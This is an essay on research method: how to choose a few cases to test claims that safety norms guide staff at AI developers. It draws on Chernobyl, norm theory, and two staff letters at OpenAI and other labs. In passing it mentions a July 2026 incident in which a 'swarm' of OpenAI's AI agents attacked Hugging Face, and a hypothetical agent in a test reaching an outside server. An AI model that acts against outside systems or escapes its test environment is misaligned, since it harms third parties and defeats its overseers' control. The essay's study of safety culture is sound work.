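# Choosing cases to test claims about safety culture inside AI developers

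## Safety culture, AI developers and the study of single cases

Safety culture is the lasting pattern of norms, beliefs and habits through which an organisation deals with danger. The idea began in nuclear power and spread to aviation and later to hospitals. In the past few years it has also become common in discussions of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Former staff, journalists and bloggers describe developers' safety cultures as strong or broken. Their claims are often about safety norms, which are shared expectations among staff about how to act when work may be dangerous, backed by colleagues' approval or disapproval.

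Claims about safety culture inside AI developers are hard to test. There are few developers and they keep most of their work confidential, so nobody can collect data on hundreds of them and look for a correlation. Researchers can sometimes study a few cases closely instead. Political scientists and sociologists of accidents have developed rules for choosing those cases and for judging how far a finding applies beyond them.

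### Which companies, and why outsiders care

The number of AI developers depends on who draws up the list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six companies in mid-2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum, an industry non-profit, admits firms that can "develop or deploy" frontier models at scale, so a firm might qualify without training such a model itself. It also requires a proven commitment to safety, so its list is a poor sample for estimating how common that commitment is. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that grades companies on safety, covered nine developers in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral. If Google and its DeepMind unit count as one, the two lists share four companies and include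 eleven in total.

Outsiders care how staff at AI developers behave because so much is left to the companies' discretion. In autumn 2026 five developers and the chip maker Nvidia promised to "self-police" AI development, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Self-policing depends heavily on what engineers do when a test result looks bad shortly before a launch. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes an early version of this argument, that rules and procedures are not enough unless the members of an organisation internalise them and treat safety as a goal of their work rather than a constraint on it.

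The former employee was David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after more than three years there. He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework (its written policy on dangerous capabilities) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the problem was cultural and went deeper than specific rules or laws. One of his examples was from July 2026, when a "swarm" of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act without step-by-step human direction) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Robinson called such incidents "typical of the industry", according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

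The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared companies in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He judged that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture but that much of its staff does not share it, and that OpenAI's cultural problems "clearly run deeper". He drew on both conversations with employees and recent events. Nolan (November 2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company that was losing some of the allies who had helped build it.

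These people may well be right, and Robinson in particular saw a great deal from the inside. But "typical of the industry" also describes companies he did not work for. Generalising from one organisation to a whole class of them requires a further argument, and the concept of safety culture has had this problem since it was first used.

### Where the term came from

On 26 April 1986 a power surge during a test destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Four months later Soviet scientists described the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the phrase "safety culture" in its summary report on the meeting. INSAG expanded on the idea in 1988, but people still interpreted the phrase in different ways. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as "that assembly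 of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants.

The concept of safety culture came out of one accident, Chernobyl, and the accepted account of that accident then changed. INSAG's 1986 report relied on the Soviet presentation, which put nearly all the blame on the operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG, 1992) drew on two later Soviet inquiries and shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators inserted them, and to a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. Some acts that INSAG had listed as rule violations turned out not to be violations, though INSAG still held that the operators had made very bad judgements at critical moments. INSAG kept the concept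 of safety culture and applied it more widely, now finding safety culture deficient "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations".

INSAG extended its conclusions from Chernobyl to the whole Soviet nuclear industry, partly on evidence from other plants. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and an observation at the Ignalina plant in 1983 had both pointed to the reactor's design faults, and designers and regulators had done little about either. For working practices, though, INSAG wrote only that "it may be assumed" that those at Chernobyl were typical. One of the Soviet inquiries cited psychological studies that compared the Chernobyl staff with staff at other plants and found them no better and no worse. This is a proper check on whether a case resembles its population, but it covers the staff's personalities and qualifications, not the practices that INSAG's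 claim was about.

The first account also persisted after it was revised. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* notes that later literature rarely reflects the new findings, partly because large bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had finished their own analyses before the revision came out.

### Culture, climate and written policy

INSAG meant the term as a standard that a plant either met or failed to meet. The definition that researchers now use most, which Britain's Health and Safety Commission adopted in 1993, is closer to neutral. It refers to the values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour that determine how committed an organisation is to safety and how well it manages it. By that definition every AI developer has a safety culture, though it may be a terrible one. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* (Ellis, Falkland and colleagues,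 2023) reports more than 51 definitions and at least 220 questionnaires across different industries.

Most of those questionnaires measure safety climate, which is narrower than safety culture and consists of what staff say about safety at one moment. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a widely used hospital survey, uses the term "climate" because it takes a snapshot of what frontline workers perceive, and surveys generally cannot capture the rest of a culture, such as behaviour and competence. Many researchers still use the two words interchangeably, as Ellis and colleagues do for convenience. The difference matters for AI developers. If a company polled its engineers in the week after a serious incident, their answers might be far gloomier than a month earlier, even though the way they work had hardly changed.

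Written safety policy is also distinct from safety culture, and a company can rewrite a policy quickly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. If the evaluators are right, the companies' leaders made certain decisions that might be a symptom of a changing culture, but a researcher would have to look at what staff did before and after to find out. Conduct can also differ from policy when the policy hasn't changed. INSAG found that in the Soviet nuclear industry, many of the requirements of a safety culture already existed in regulations that nobody enforced.

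It is easy to mistake evidence about a developer's safety documents for evidence about its conduct, because the documents are public and the conduct mostly isn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that developers publish, and one item in its scheme reads "The company has a strong risk culture". One developer scored 75 percent on it because its document mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. That score is a reasonable grade for the document but nearly worthless as a measure of culture, since any company can publish such a statement. INSAG anticipated this problem in 1991, when it predicted that every organisation, on reading a description of good safety culture, would say "But this is what we do already". It also warned that good practices do not suffice if people apply them mechanically. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026)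 make a similar point about AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*: documentation helps when teams use it to work through design choices, but otherwise it can become an expensive ritual.

### Cases and populations

A case is one bounded instance that a researcher studies in depth, but scholars have never agreed on a fuller definition, as Levy (2008) observes in *Case Studies*. His own test is to ask of any case study, "what is this a case of?" On this view, parts of the Cuban missile crisis are cases of coercive diplomacy, crisis management or how leaders think under pressure, but the crisis as a whole is not a case. Likewise, the attack on Hugging Face could be a case of how engineers contain a test that has gone wrong, or of how a company tells outsiders about an accident. A study of the first might have no bearing on the second.

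The population of a general claim is the full set of instances it is about. People who claim that safety norms guide staff at AI developers seldom say whether they mean only the nine companies on the Institute's list or also any that join them in the next decade.

Levy calls a study idiographic if it aims to describe or explain a single episode for its own sake, as most historians do, and he distinguishes this from studies that generate or test hypotheses about a wider class. An idiographic account of how OpenAI came to pause a training run could be thorough, accurate and useful without showing what Anthropic would have done. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, reserve the term "case study" for work that aims to explain the wider class. Choosing a case is a problem only in such work, because the case must represent that class.

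A single case can also provide many observations. In 1966 the psychologist Donald Campbell pressed the objection that one case cannot separate many possible causes, much as one equation cannot determine ten unknowns. He withdrew it in 1975 because he had come to think that a theory about one case usually yields dozens of predictions about other features of that case, each of which a researcher can check. If safety norms really guided a launch decision, their influence should be visible in who raised concerns, how colleagues treated them and what happened to the schedule.

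The choice of unit matters just as much when there are few companies to study. If the unit is the company, OpenAI is one case, but if the unit is a decision, the 12 launches whose safety reports Robinson oversaw are 12 possible cases. A researcher could also compare periods, such as the year before and the year after a change of policy. Smaller units provide more cases, but the 12 launches are not 12 independent tests, because they involved many of the same people, who presumably learned from one launch to the next. They are also all OpenAI launches, so a researcher could learn a lot about OpenAI from 12 consistent results but rather little about DeepSeek.

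### Why not choose at random?

Seawright and Gerring used a small simulation to show why random sampling, which a pollster would use to learn about a population, fails for case studies. They imagined a population whose cases score between 0 and 1 on some variable, with a true average of 0.5. They then drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases each and 500 of five cases each, and took the mean of every sample.

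Neither procedure is biased, since the sample means averaged 0.499 for the large samples and 0.508 for the small ones. But the means of the small samples vary much more. Their standard deviation, which measures how far a typical sample lands from the centre, was about 0.128 with five cases, compared with about 0.009 with 1,000. Roughly one five-case sample in three will therefore miss the true average by more than 0.128. A researcher who has one sample rather than 500 cannot tell whether it misses by that much.

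The figures fit the textbook formula, in which the standard deviation of a sample mean is σ/√n. Here n is the number of cases and σ is the standard deviation of the population, about 0.289 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula assumes a very large population. With only nine developers, the standard deviation of the mean is somewhat smaller, because a sample of five includes more than half of them. The correction for small populations multiplies the result by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the population. For a sample of five, this gives about 0.09 if the nine scores are as spread out as in the simulation. But five is an optimistic number of developers to study, and for a sample of two the figure is about 0.19.

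A random draw also works only if the companies drawn cooperate. Four of nine companies (Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Admitting an observer is a larger request than answering a survey, so a plan to observe two randomly chosen companies will probably have to replace them with companies that are willing to take part.

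Scholars often choose a case because it is available to them. Seawright and Gerring accept time, money, expertise and access as legitimate reasons for choosing a case, but point out that none of them justifies preferring one case to another as evidence. They ask researchers who choose this way to work out afterwards how the case compares with the rest of the population of cases. Researchers can instead choose a case for what it can reveal about a claim. A deviant case has an outcome that differs sharply from what a stated model predicts. A critical case is one where a claim is especially likely to hold, or especially likely to fail, so that the opposite result is informative. An extreme case has a very unusual value on one variable, whatever any model predicts.

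Scholars developed these methods to study states, wars and accidents. Seawright and Gerring's running example plots countries' wealth against how democratic they are, and Levy wrote for students of war and peace. The statistical versions of Seawright and Gerring's techniques need a reasonably large population and data on its key variables. Countries suit them because there are well over a hundred, with published figures on most. Even the non-statistical versions require some knowledge of the population, and little is known about how staff behave inside most AI developers.

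There are few published applications to AI developers. Kroll and colleagues come fairly close because they apply lessons from nuclear, space and aviation disasters to AI, but many of their AI examples are products already in use, such as a hospital algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. When they suggest that unrepresentative teams may explain the failures of certain image-recognition products, they caution, "We do not know the composition of the teams that created these products".

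## What it means for safety norms to coordinate staff

People who say that safety norms guide staff at AI developers can fit almost any event to the claim. They can credit the norms when engineers halt a risky experiment, and when engineers carry on, they can say that the norms may have been too weak or the experiment less risky than it looked. To test the claim, a researcher has to separate norms from the other things that make people behave safely, and then name some conduct that would contradict it.

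Staff coordinate by norm when they act in compatible ways because each expects the others to follow the norm, not because of an order, a written rule or pay. Suppose an engineer notices one night that an AI agent in a test has reached a server outside the company. She shuts the test down without being told to, although this will set her team back a week. She does so because she expects the colleague who takes over in the morning to investigate rather than restart it. He investigates, also without being told to, because he expects her and the rest of the team to think badly of him if he doesn't.

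### Expectations among colleagues

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists in a group if enough members know a rule and prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two expectations. They must believe that enough of the others follow the rule (the empirical expectation), and that enough of the others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (the normative expectation). An engineer who loses either expectation may therefore abandon the rule even if her own opinion of it hasn't changed.

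Staff can privately agree about safety without sharing a norm. Every engineer at a company might think that teams should delay a launch after a bad test result, but if each believes that colleagues would resent the delay, the launches will go ahead on time. A group can also keep up a norm that most of its members privately doubt. A questionnaire that covers only staff's own opinions about safety would miss both situations. It would also need questions about what they expect their colleagues to do, and what those colleagues would think of someone who did otherwise.

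David Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen, so staff have to trust managers to use their discretion fairly. Managers can earn that trust by following a simple principle that staff will recognise even in situations nobody foresaw. Kreps largely identified corporate culture with such a principle and the means of communicating it. To keep the principle's meaning clear, managers must sometimes apply it even when another decision would serve the firm better in that case. At an AI developer, the principle might be that nobody suffers for stopping a test in good faith. If managers punish one engineer whose halt turned out to be unnecessary, everyone else has a reason to doubt the principle.

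People who run a nuclear plant can't learn by trial and error when the first error may be a catastrophe, and in an emergency they may have no time to ask headquarters. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that culture lets an organisation be centralised and decentralised at once. Its members absorb the same assumptions in advance, partly from stories about past near misses, and can then make separate decisions that fit together.

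On all three accounts, norms matter a great deal in situations that instructions don't cover, so those are good situations in which to look for them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack may have been one. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the investigation unprecedented and write that OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies during it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, and by their account he upheld long-standing norms about working with third parties. They have a personal stake in this account, since OpenAI dismissed all three in October 2026. They add that their former colleagues no longer know where the line is. On Bicchieri's account, a norm could weaken in this way, with people's expectations changing before their private opinions do.

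### Orders, rules, money and hiring

Staff can behave as though they share a safety norm for at least four other reasons, and the most obvious is that someone told them to. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. If engineers stopped only when that decision reached them, they were obeying an order. A researcher with access to internal messages could check whether anyone had stopped work before the instruction arrived. But people who stop early may be guessing what their boss will want, so a case in which a manager wanted to continue would be even more informative. The researcher could then see whether staff refused and whether their colleagues backed them.

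Written rules are harder to separate from norms because companies often write down what staff already expect of each other. For example, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's safety policy includes a pledge to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. A pause at that level would be equally consistent with a norm and a rule. Researchers can distinguish the two when the rule changes. If management deletes the pledge but staff still expect a pause and disapprove of anyone who continues development, they are following a norm. A norm is unlikely if their conduct changes on the same day as the document.

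Financial interest could explain either going ahead with a launch or stopping it, because staff who own shares gain if the launch raises the company's value and lose if a disaster destroys it. A researcher has to work out which choice would benefit staff financially before looking at what they did. The best cases are those where financial interest conflicts with the safety norm. If people whose bonus depends on a launch date still delay the launch, and colleagues with no financial stake behave the same way, money explains rather little of their behavior.

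A developer may also hire people who already believe that one should stop dangerous work. They would stop it even without their colleagues' approval, and their actions would fit together because they share that belief. To distinguish shared belief from a norm, a researcher needs a case where the expectations change but the people stay the same, such as an engineer moving to a team where nobody else halts tests. She will keep halting them if she acted from conviction, but will probably stop doing so if she was following a norm. Moves between companies allow a similar comparison; Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. But people choose where they move, often because they like the culture there, so the comparison never fully separates norms from convictions.

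Several of these explanations may apply to the same decision. A rule that people follow for years can become a norm, and a company with a reputation for caution will attract cautious applicants. Colleagues' approval and disapproval keep a norm in place, so peer pressure is part of the norm explanation rather than a fifth one. But colleagues can press each other to do many things besides work safely, so a researcher who finds strong peer pressure still has to find out which behavior it encourages.

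### Three versions of one claim

The claim that safety norms coordinate staff could mean at least three things. "Escalate" here means to report a danger to someone with the power to stop the work.

- Universal version: wherever staff widely share safety norms, they stop or escalate dangerous work without an instruction.
- Necessary version: no developer stops profitable work for safety unless its staff widely share such norms.
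- Tendency version: stronger norms make it more likely that staff will stop dangerous work.

The universal version rules out a company where staff widely share the norms, recognise that some work is dangerous, and carry on without telling anyone. One confirmed example would refute it. A company where staff raise the alarm and managers overrule them would be consistent with it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. Kroll and colleagues recount that pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from prevailing. Because the engineers did escalate, the launch alone would not contradict the universal version, though few people would call it a success for safety norms.

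One example would again be enough to refute the necessary version: a developer that gives up profitable work for safety even though its staff don't share such norms, perhaps because its chief executive insists or its board fears lawsuits. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. If legally compelled stops like this one count, a government could refute the necessary version by shutting down a careless company's work, even though the shutdown would be no evidence about the company's norms. It is better to limit the version to stops that the developer could lawfully have avoided.

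The tendency version is a claim about probabilities. For work of similar danger,

P(staff stop | strong norms) > P(staff stop | weak norms).

This inequality rules out a pattern across many cases in which staff with strong norms stop no more often than staff with weak ones. No single event can contradict it, because even a team with very strong norms may sometimes carry on.

The universal and necessary versions can each be true without the other. If norms always coordinate staff but orders alone sometimes do too, only the universal version is true. If norms are needed to coordinate staff but aren't enough on their own, only the necessary version is true.

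Both versions depend on what "widely share" means, which has to be measured separately from the outcome. If a researcher infers that staff shared the norm from the fact that they stopped work, the universal version becomes true by definition. A researcher could instead decide beforehand that staff widely share a norm if at least four in five of them, in private interviews, expect their colleagues to halt dangerous work and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. That threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents the researcher from adjusting it after a disappointing result. "Dangerous" also needs to be defined beforehand, based on what staff knew at the time and not on whether anything later went wrong.

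### The staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Monday, staff were signing a letter that accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The signers wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft, which had just hired Altman, unless all the directors resigned and reinstated him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that around 500 people signed at first and that the number passed 700 the same afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that it reached 747 of the company's 770 employees by the end of the day. Altman was back as chief executive within days.

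The staff certainly coordinated, and they did so without orders from the board, which had formal authority over the company. But the dispute probably wasn't about safety. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a leaked memo that the dismissal followed a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety practices. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, had a much lower opinion of him but agreed on this point. She told Greenberg (2025), in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, that the story of safety versus progress had no connection with reality. Fortune (2026) reported that in court in 2026 she attributed the decision to a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Nobody had halted dangerous work, so the episode isn't evidence for or against the universal version.

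Money gave staff a strong reason to sign. They were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported instead that Thrive Capital, the lead investor, was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could persuade him to return. Either way, anyone who hoped to sell had reason to want him back. Microsoft had also assured staff that it had a job for each of them, which lowered the risk of making the threat. But staff who followed Altman to Microsoft could have lost the share sale, so for people with shares, the letter made most financial sense if they expected the threat to work.

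Loyalty and peer pressure are harder to assess from the number of signatures. Suppose 500 people would have signed regardless of what their colleagues did, and another 250 signed only because they saw those 500 names. The total would be 750, and it would have grown in much the same way if all 750 had wanted to sign from the start but heard about the letter at different times. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know when each person signed, how many shares they held, and which of their close colleagues had already signed.

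Toner's account suggests that fear also played a part. She told Greenberg that quite a lot of people had bad things to say about a powerful person but kept quiet while they expected him to stay in power. Toner had a strong motive to believe that the board had silent supporters. Still, only 23 employees had not signed the letter by Monday night, and an employee who agreed with the board might well have signed to avoid being one of them.

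At least one person signed the letter for a reason other than confidence in Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and had helped to remove him. According to Fortune, he later testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Such loyalty to OpenAI could exist alongside a low opinion of its chief executive. It is not known how many others signed for the same reason. The letter may well reflect a norm of standing by colleagues, which could help or harm safety depending on what those colleagues want.

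### *Pacing the Frontier*

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was explicitly about danger. Staff of several developers published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

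thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives figures from the evening of publication, with headcounts that come from LinkedIn and are therefore rough. Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signers at 394. The table sets that number against the July headcount for want of a better one.

| Letter and company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, OpenAI | 747 | 770 | 97% |
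| July 2026, Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| July 2026, Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| July 2026, OpenAI, first evening | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| July 2026, OpenAI, later count | 394 | 10,473 | about 3.8% |

The numbers don't show that staff at OpenAI care far more about their chief executive than about safety. The 2023 letter concerned an emergency that threatened everyone's job, and the company was then small enough for most people to know whether a colleague had signed. By 2026 it had more than ten times as many staff, many of whom may never have considered signing. thezvi thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and the signers did include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Some staff might also not have signed because they thought the request was too weak or the government was the wrong recipient.

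The people who signed did not agree on very much. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list, preserves 70 of their comments. One Anthropic engineer wrote that the present pace was not yet dangerous, while a colleague in operations called the industry's whole project "insane and suicidal". An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead. The organisers had worded the request so that all of these people could accept it. A signature is therefore decent evidence that someone wants governments to prepare for a slowdown, but weak evidence that they would halt a test next week or expect a colleague to do so.

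Signing also required little sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signers were hardly defying their employers, and a slowdown that bound every company equally would not put their own at a disadvantage. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, who once led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, signed it two months after testifying that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million. He might lose a lot of money in a real slowdown, but he lost none by signing, so his signature can't show that he would put safety before money.

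Stronger safety norms among Anthropic's staff could explain its larger share of signers. But the company may also have hired people who were already worried, or staff may have followed a chief executive who had signed himself. Peer pressure is an unlikely motive for some of the signers across the companies, because 267 of the 1,134 in akrolsmir's copy were anonymous, and an anonymous signer can't win anybody's approval. Some of them may have feared disapproval at work, while others may have wanted to avoid messages from strangers.

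Two of the comments come close to Bicchieri's theory. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the companies see that everyone else also thinks they need to slow down. Both treated the letter as a way to change expectations. If they are right, it may have helped create a new norm, and a researcher would look for its effects in the following months, for example by checking whether teams with many signers began to escalate more often.

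The signers, however, had in mind coordination between companies. Many thought that competition prevents any one developer from slowing down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Taken literally, this seems to conflict with Altman's statement that OpenAI had paused its training after the breach, though a short pause to fix a security problem is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind for a year. If Gao is right about the larger sacrifice, staff could share strong safety norms, escalate every danger they see, and still work for a company that carries on. That would not refute the universal and necessary versions of the claim, but neither would then reassure outsiders much.

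### Whether culture is a separate cause

Kroll and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. They warn against treating a safety culture as a component with predictable effects, and cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers think of culture as an operating system they can install. They see culture as the setting, shaped by history and power, in which people work out how they ought to act. Culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

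They also think that incentives and constant hurry erode the culture, which is a serious problem for all three versions of the claim. If a developer is short of money, its managers may rush launches and also teach staff to keep bad news to themselves. A researcher who compared it with a richer developer would find weaker norms and fewer halts at the poorer one, and might conclude that the weaker norms led to fewer halts when the shortage of money caused both.

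The objection probably defeats any attempt to predict each developer's conduct from a single culture score. It is weaker against a claim about one norm, such as the expectation that anyone may halt a test that has reached an outside network. That expectation can change at a known time while pay, deadlines and managers stay the same, for example after a respected engineer halts a test and her colleagues publicly defend her. A researcher can then compare what people did before and after the change.

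Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety when they help operators get past hierarchy and rigid roles. They also cite experiments in which having someone play devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or when the others regarded it as a formality. This is close to the difference between a rule and a norm, because a company can assign somebody to object without anyone expecting the objection to matter.

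Their point about the organisation's prior decision still stands, and it suggests that the universal version needs a scope condition, a stated limit on where the claim is meant to hold. Staff with no authority can escalate, but they may be unable to stop anything. One could therefore limit the part about stopping to developers whose managers have agreed in advance to respect a halt. This makes the claim more plausible, but it also lets its defenders excuse any failure by saying that the staff lacked authority. If the managers put their agreement in writing, they have made a rule, so an engineer who halts a test may simply be following it.

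## What a few cases can refute

Thousands of white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, because the next swan may be different, but one black swan refutes the claim. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this difference between proving and refuting universal statements in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). This asymmetry should encourage a researcher who can study only two or three AI developers, because one of them may be enough to refute a universal claim about safety culture.

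Against the universal version of the claim about safety norms, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the universal version is true, then staff who widely share safety norms and recognise that some work is dangerous always stop it or escalate it.
2. At one developer, staff widely shared safety norms and recognised that some work was dangerous, but they neither stopped it nor escalated it.
3. Therefore the universal version is false.

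Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The argument against the claim that shared norms are necessary for a voluntary stop has the same form, but its second premise is that a developer without shared norms stopped voluntarily.

No such argument works against the tendency version. If teams with strong norms stop dangerous work 80 percent of the time and teams with weak norms 40 percent, the tendency version is true, but one strong-norm team in five still carries on, so finding one is no surprise. A series of such teams would be stronger evidence against it. A rival view might be that norms make no difference and every team stops 60 percent of the time. A strong-norm team that carries on is twice as probable on the rival view (0.4 against 0.2). Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should give the 80-and-40 view a probability of one third after one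 such team, and about 6 percent after four in a row.

But the tendency version doesn't specify 80 and 40 percent. Its defenders could claim 61 and 60 percent instead, and distinguishing that from no effect would take tens of thousands of decisions. A few cases can count against a tendency only if its defenders first say roughly how large they think it is.

### Blaming something other than the claim

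The second premise is much harder to establish than it looks. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. Their predictions also rest on assumptions about instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951, and argued that people can keep any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. In symbols, with H for the claim, A₁ to A₃ for the other assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

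(H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → O; not O; therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ is false.

In a study of safety norms, A₁ might be that the researcher measured the norms correctly, A₂ that the claim applies to the company, and A₃ that staff who escalate a danger leave some record of doing so.

OpenAI's 2026 pause after the Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on interpretation. If the pause was a voluntary sacrifice for safety, and if former employee David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture means that staff did not widely share safety norms, then OpenAI is a counterexample to the claim that such norms are necessary for a developer to make such a sacrifice.

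A defender of that version can dispute both conditions. Korbak's account of the investigation suggests that at least some staff shared such norms, and a culture can have serious faults while most staff still expect each other to stop dangerous work. The pause may have been a repair that any company would have made after such a breach, or a response to pressure from customers or officials. Public evidence does not show which of these replies, if any, are correct.

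The philosopher Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, accepted that scientists protect their theories in this way and often should. He thought a theory makes progress if rescuing it yields new predictions and some of them come true. A rescue that only accommodates the awkward result is merely defensive, and a theory that needs one such rescue after another is degenerating.

The political scientist Douglas Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, describes a rescue that seems to pass this test. The historian Robert Fogel asked why economic arguments against slavery gained support in the United States between 1843 and 1857, which economic historians regard as a prosperous period. This is a puzzle only for someone who thinks such arguments need a bad economy to succeed. Rather than dismiss those years as an accident, Fogel argued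 that the general prosperity hid a depression among northern workers, who may have been the decisive voters. Historians could check that against other evidence, and Dion thinks they would have missed the depression's importance if they had assumed that every social pattern has exceptions.

Suppose a researcher finds a developer whose staff carried on with dangerous work and told nobody, and a defender of the universal version answers that their norms were never really shared. That could well be true, but if the defender's only reason for thinking so is that the staff carried on, the defender could give the same answer to every future counterexample. To avoid this, the defender has to name something else that would be true if the norms were not shared. For example, messages from the previous month might show engineers expecting their colleagues to ignore a bad test result. If the researcher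 looks and finds such messages, the company was never a counterexample, but earlier halts by the same staff in the same period can no longer count as successes for a shared norm.

The researcher can prevent most of this dispute by fixing the scope conditions in advance. The parties might agree to count norms as widely shared if at least four in five staff describe them in private interviews, and to limit the claim to developers whose managers have promised to respect a halt. If nine in ten staff describe the norms and the staff then carry on in silence, the defender would have to reject a measure he accepted beforehand to deny that the norms were shared. He can still say that the interviewees lied, but he needs a reason to think so, and the same doubt applies to interviews at companies whose conduct suited him. Dion warns that researchers can abuse definitions by loosening them until every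 case fits the claim or tightening them until no case could.

Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, defend going back and forth between theory and evidence rather than settling so much beforehand. One worry is that researchers will count the same fact twice, once when it suggests a hypothesis and again when it supports it. Fairfield and Charman answer that "X and X" is logically the same as "X", so a correct calculation gives the same result even if the fact is entered twice. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, adds that scholars' understanding of scope conditions often changes during a case study, as they learn how the process works.

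A researcher who discovers halfway through a study that contractors can't halt tests should not ignore it. But calculating how probable the revised claim is requires an honest estimate of how plausible it was to begin with, and people who have just seen their claim fail are in a poor position to make one. It seems sensible to let the first case change the scope conditions, then write them down before starting the second case.

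### Small samples and necessary conditions

In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson raised a more general objection to studies of a few cases. Many of them use methods that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. In one, the method of difference, a researcher compares two cases that are alike except in one possible cause and in the outcome. If a developer with strong norms halted a risky test, and an otherwise similar one with weak norms carried on, the researcher would attribute the difference to the norms. Lieberson argued that this reasoning assumes causes are deterministic (they always produce their effect, rather than just making it more likely), that the researcher measures without error, that there is only one cause, and that causes do not interact. He thought these assumptions were normally unrealistic for social processes.

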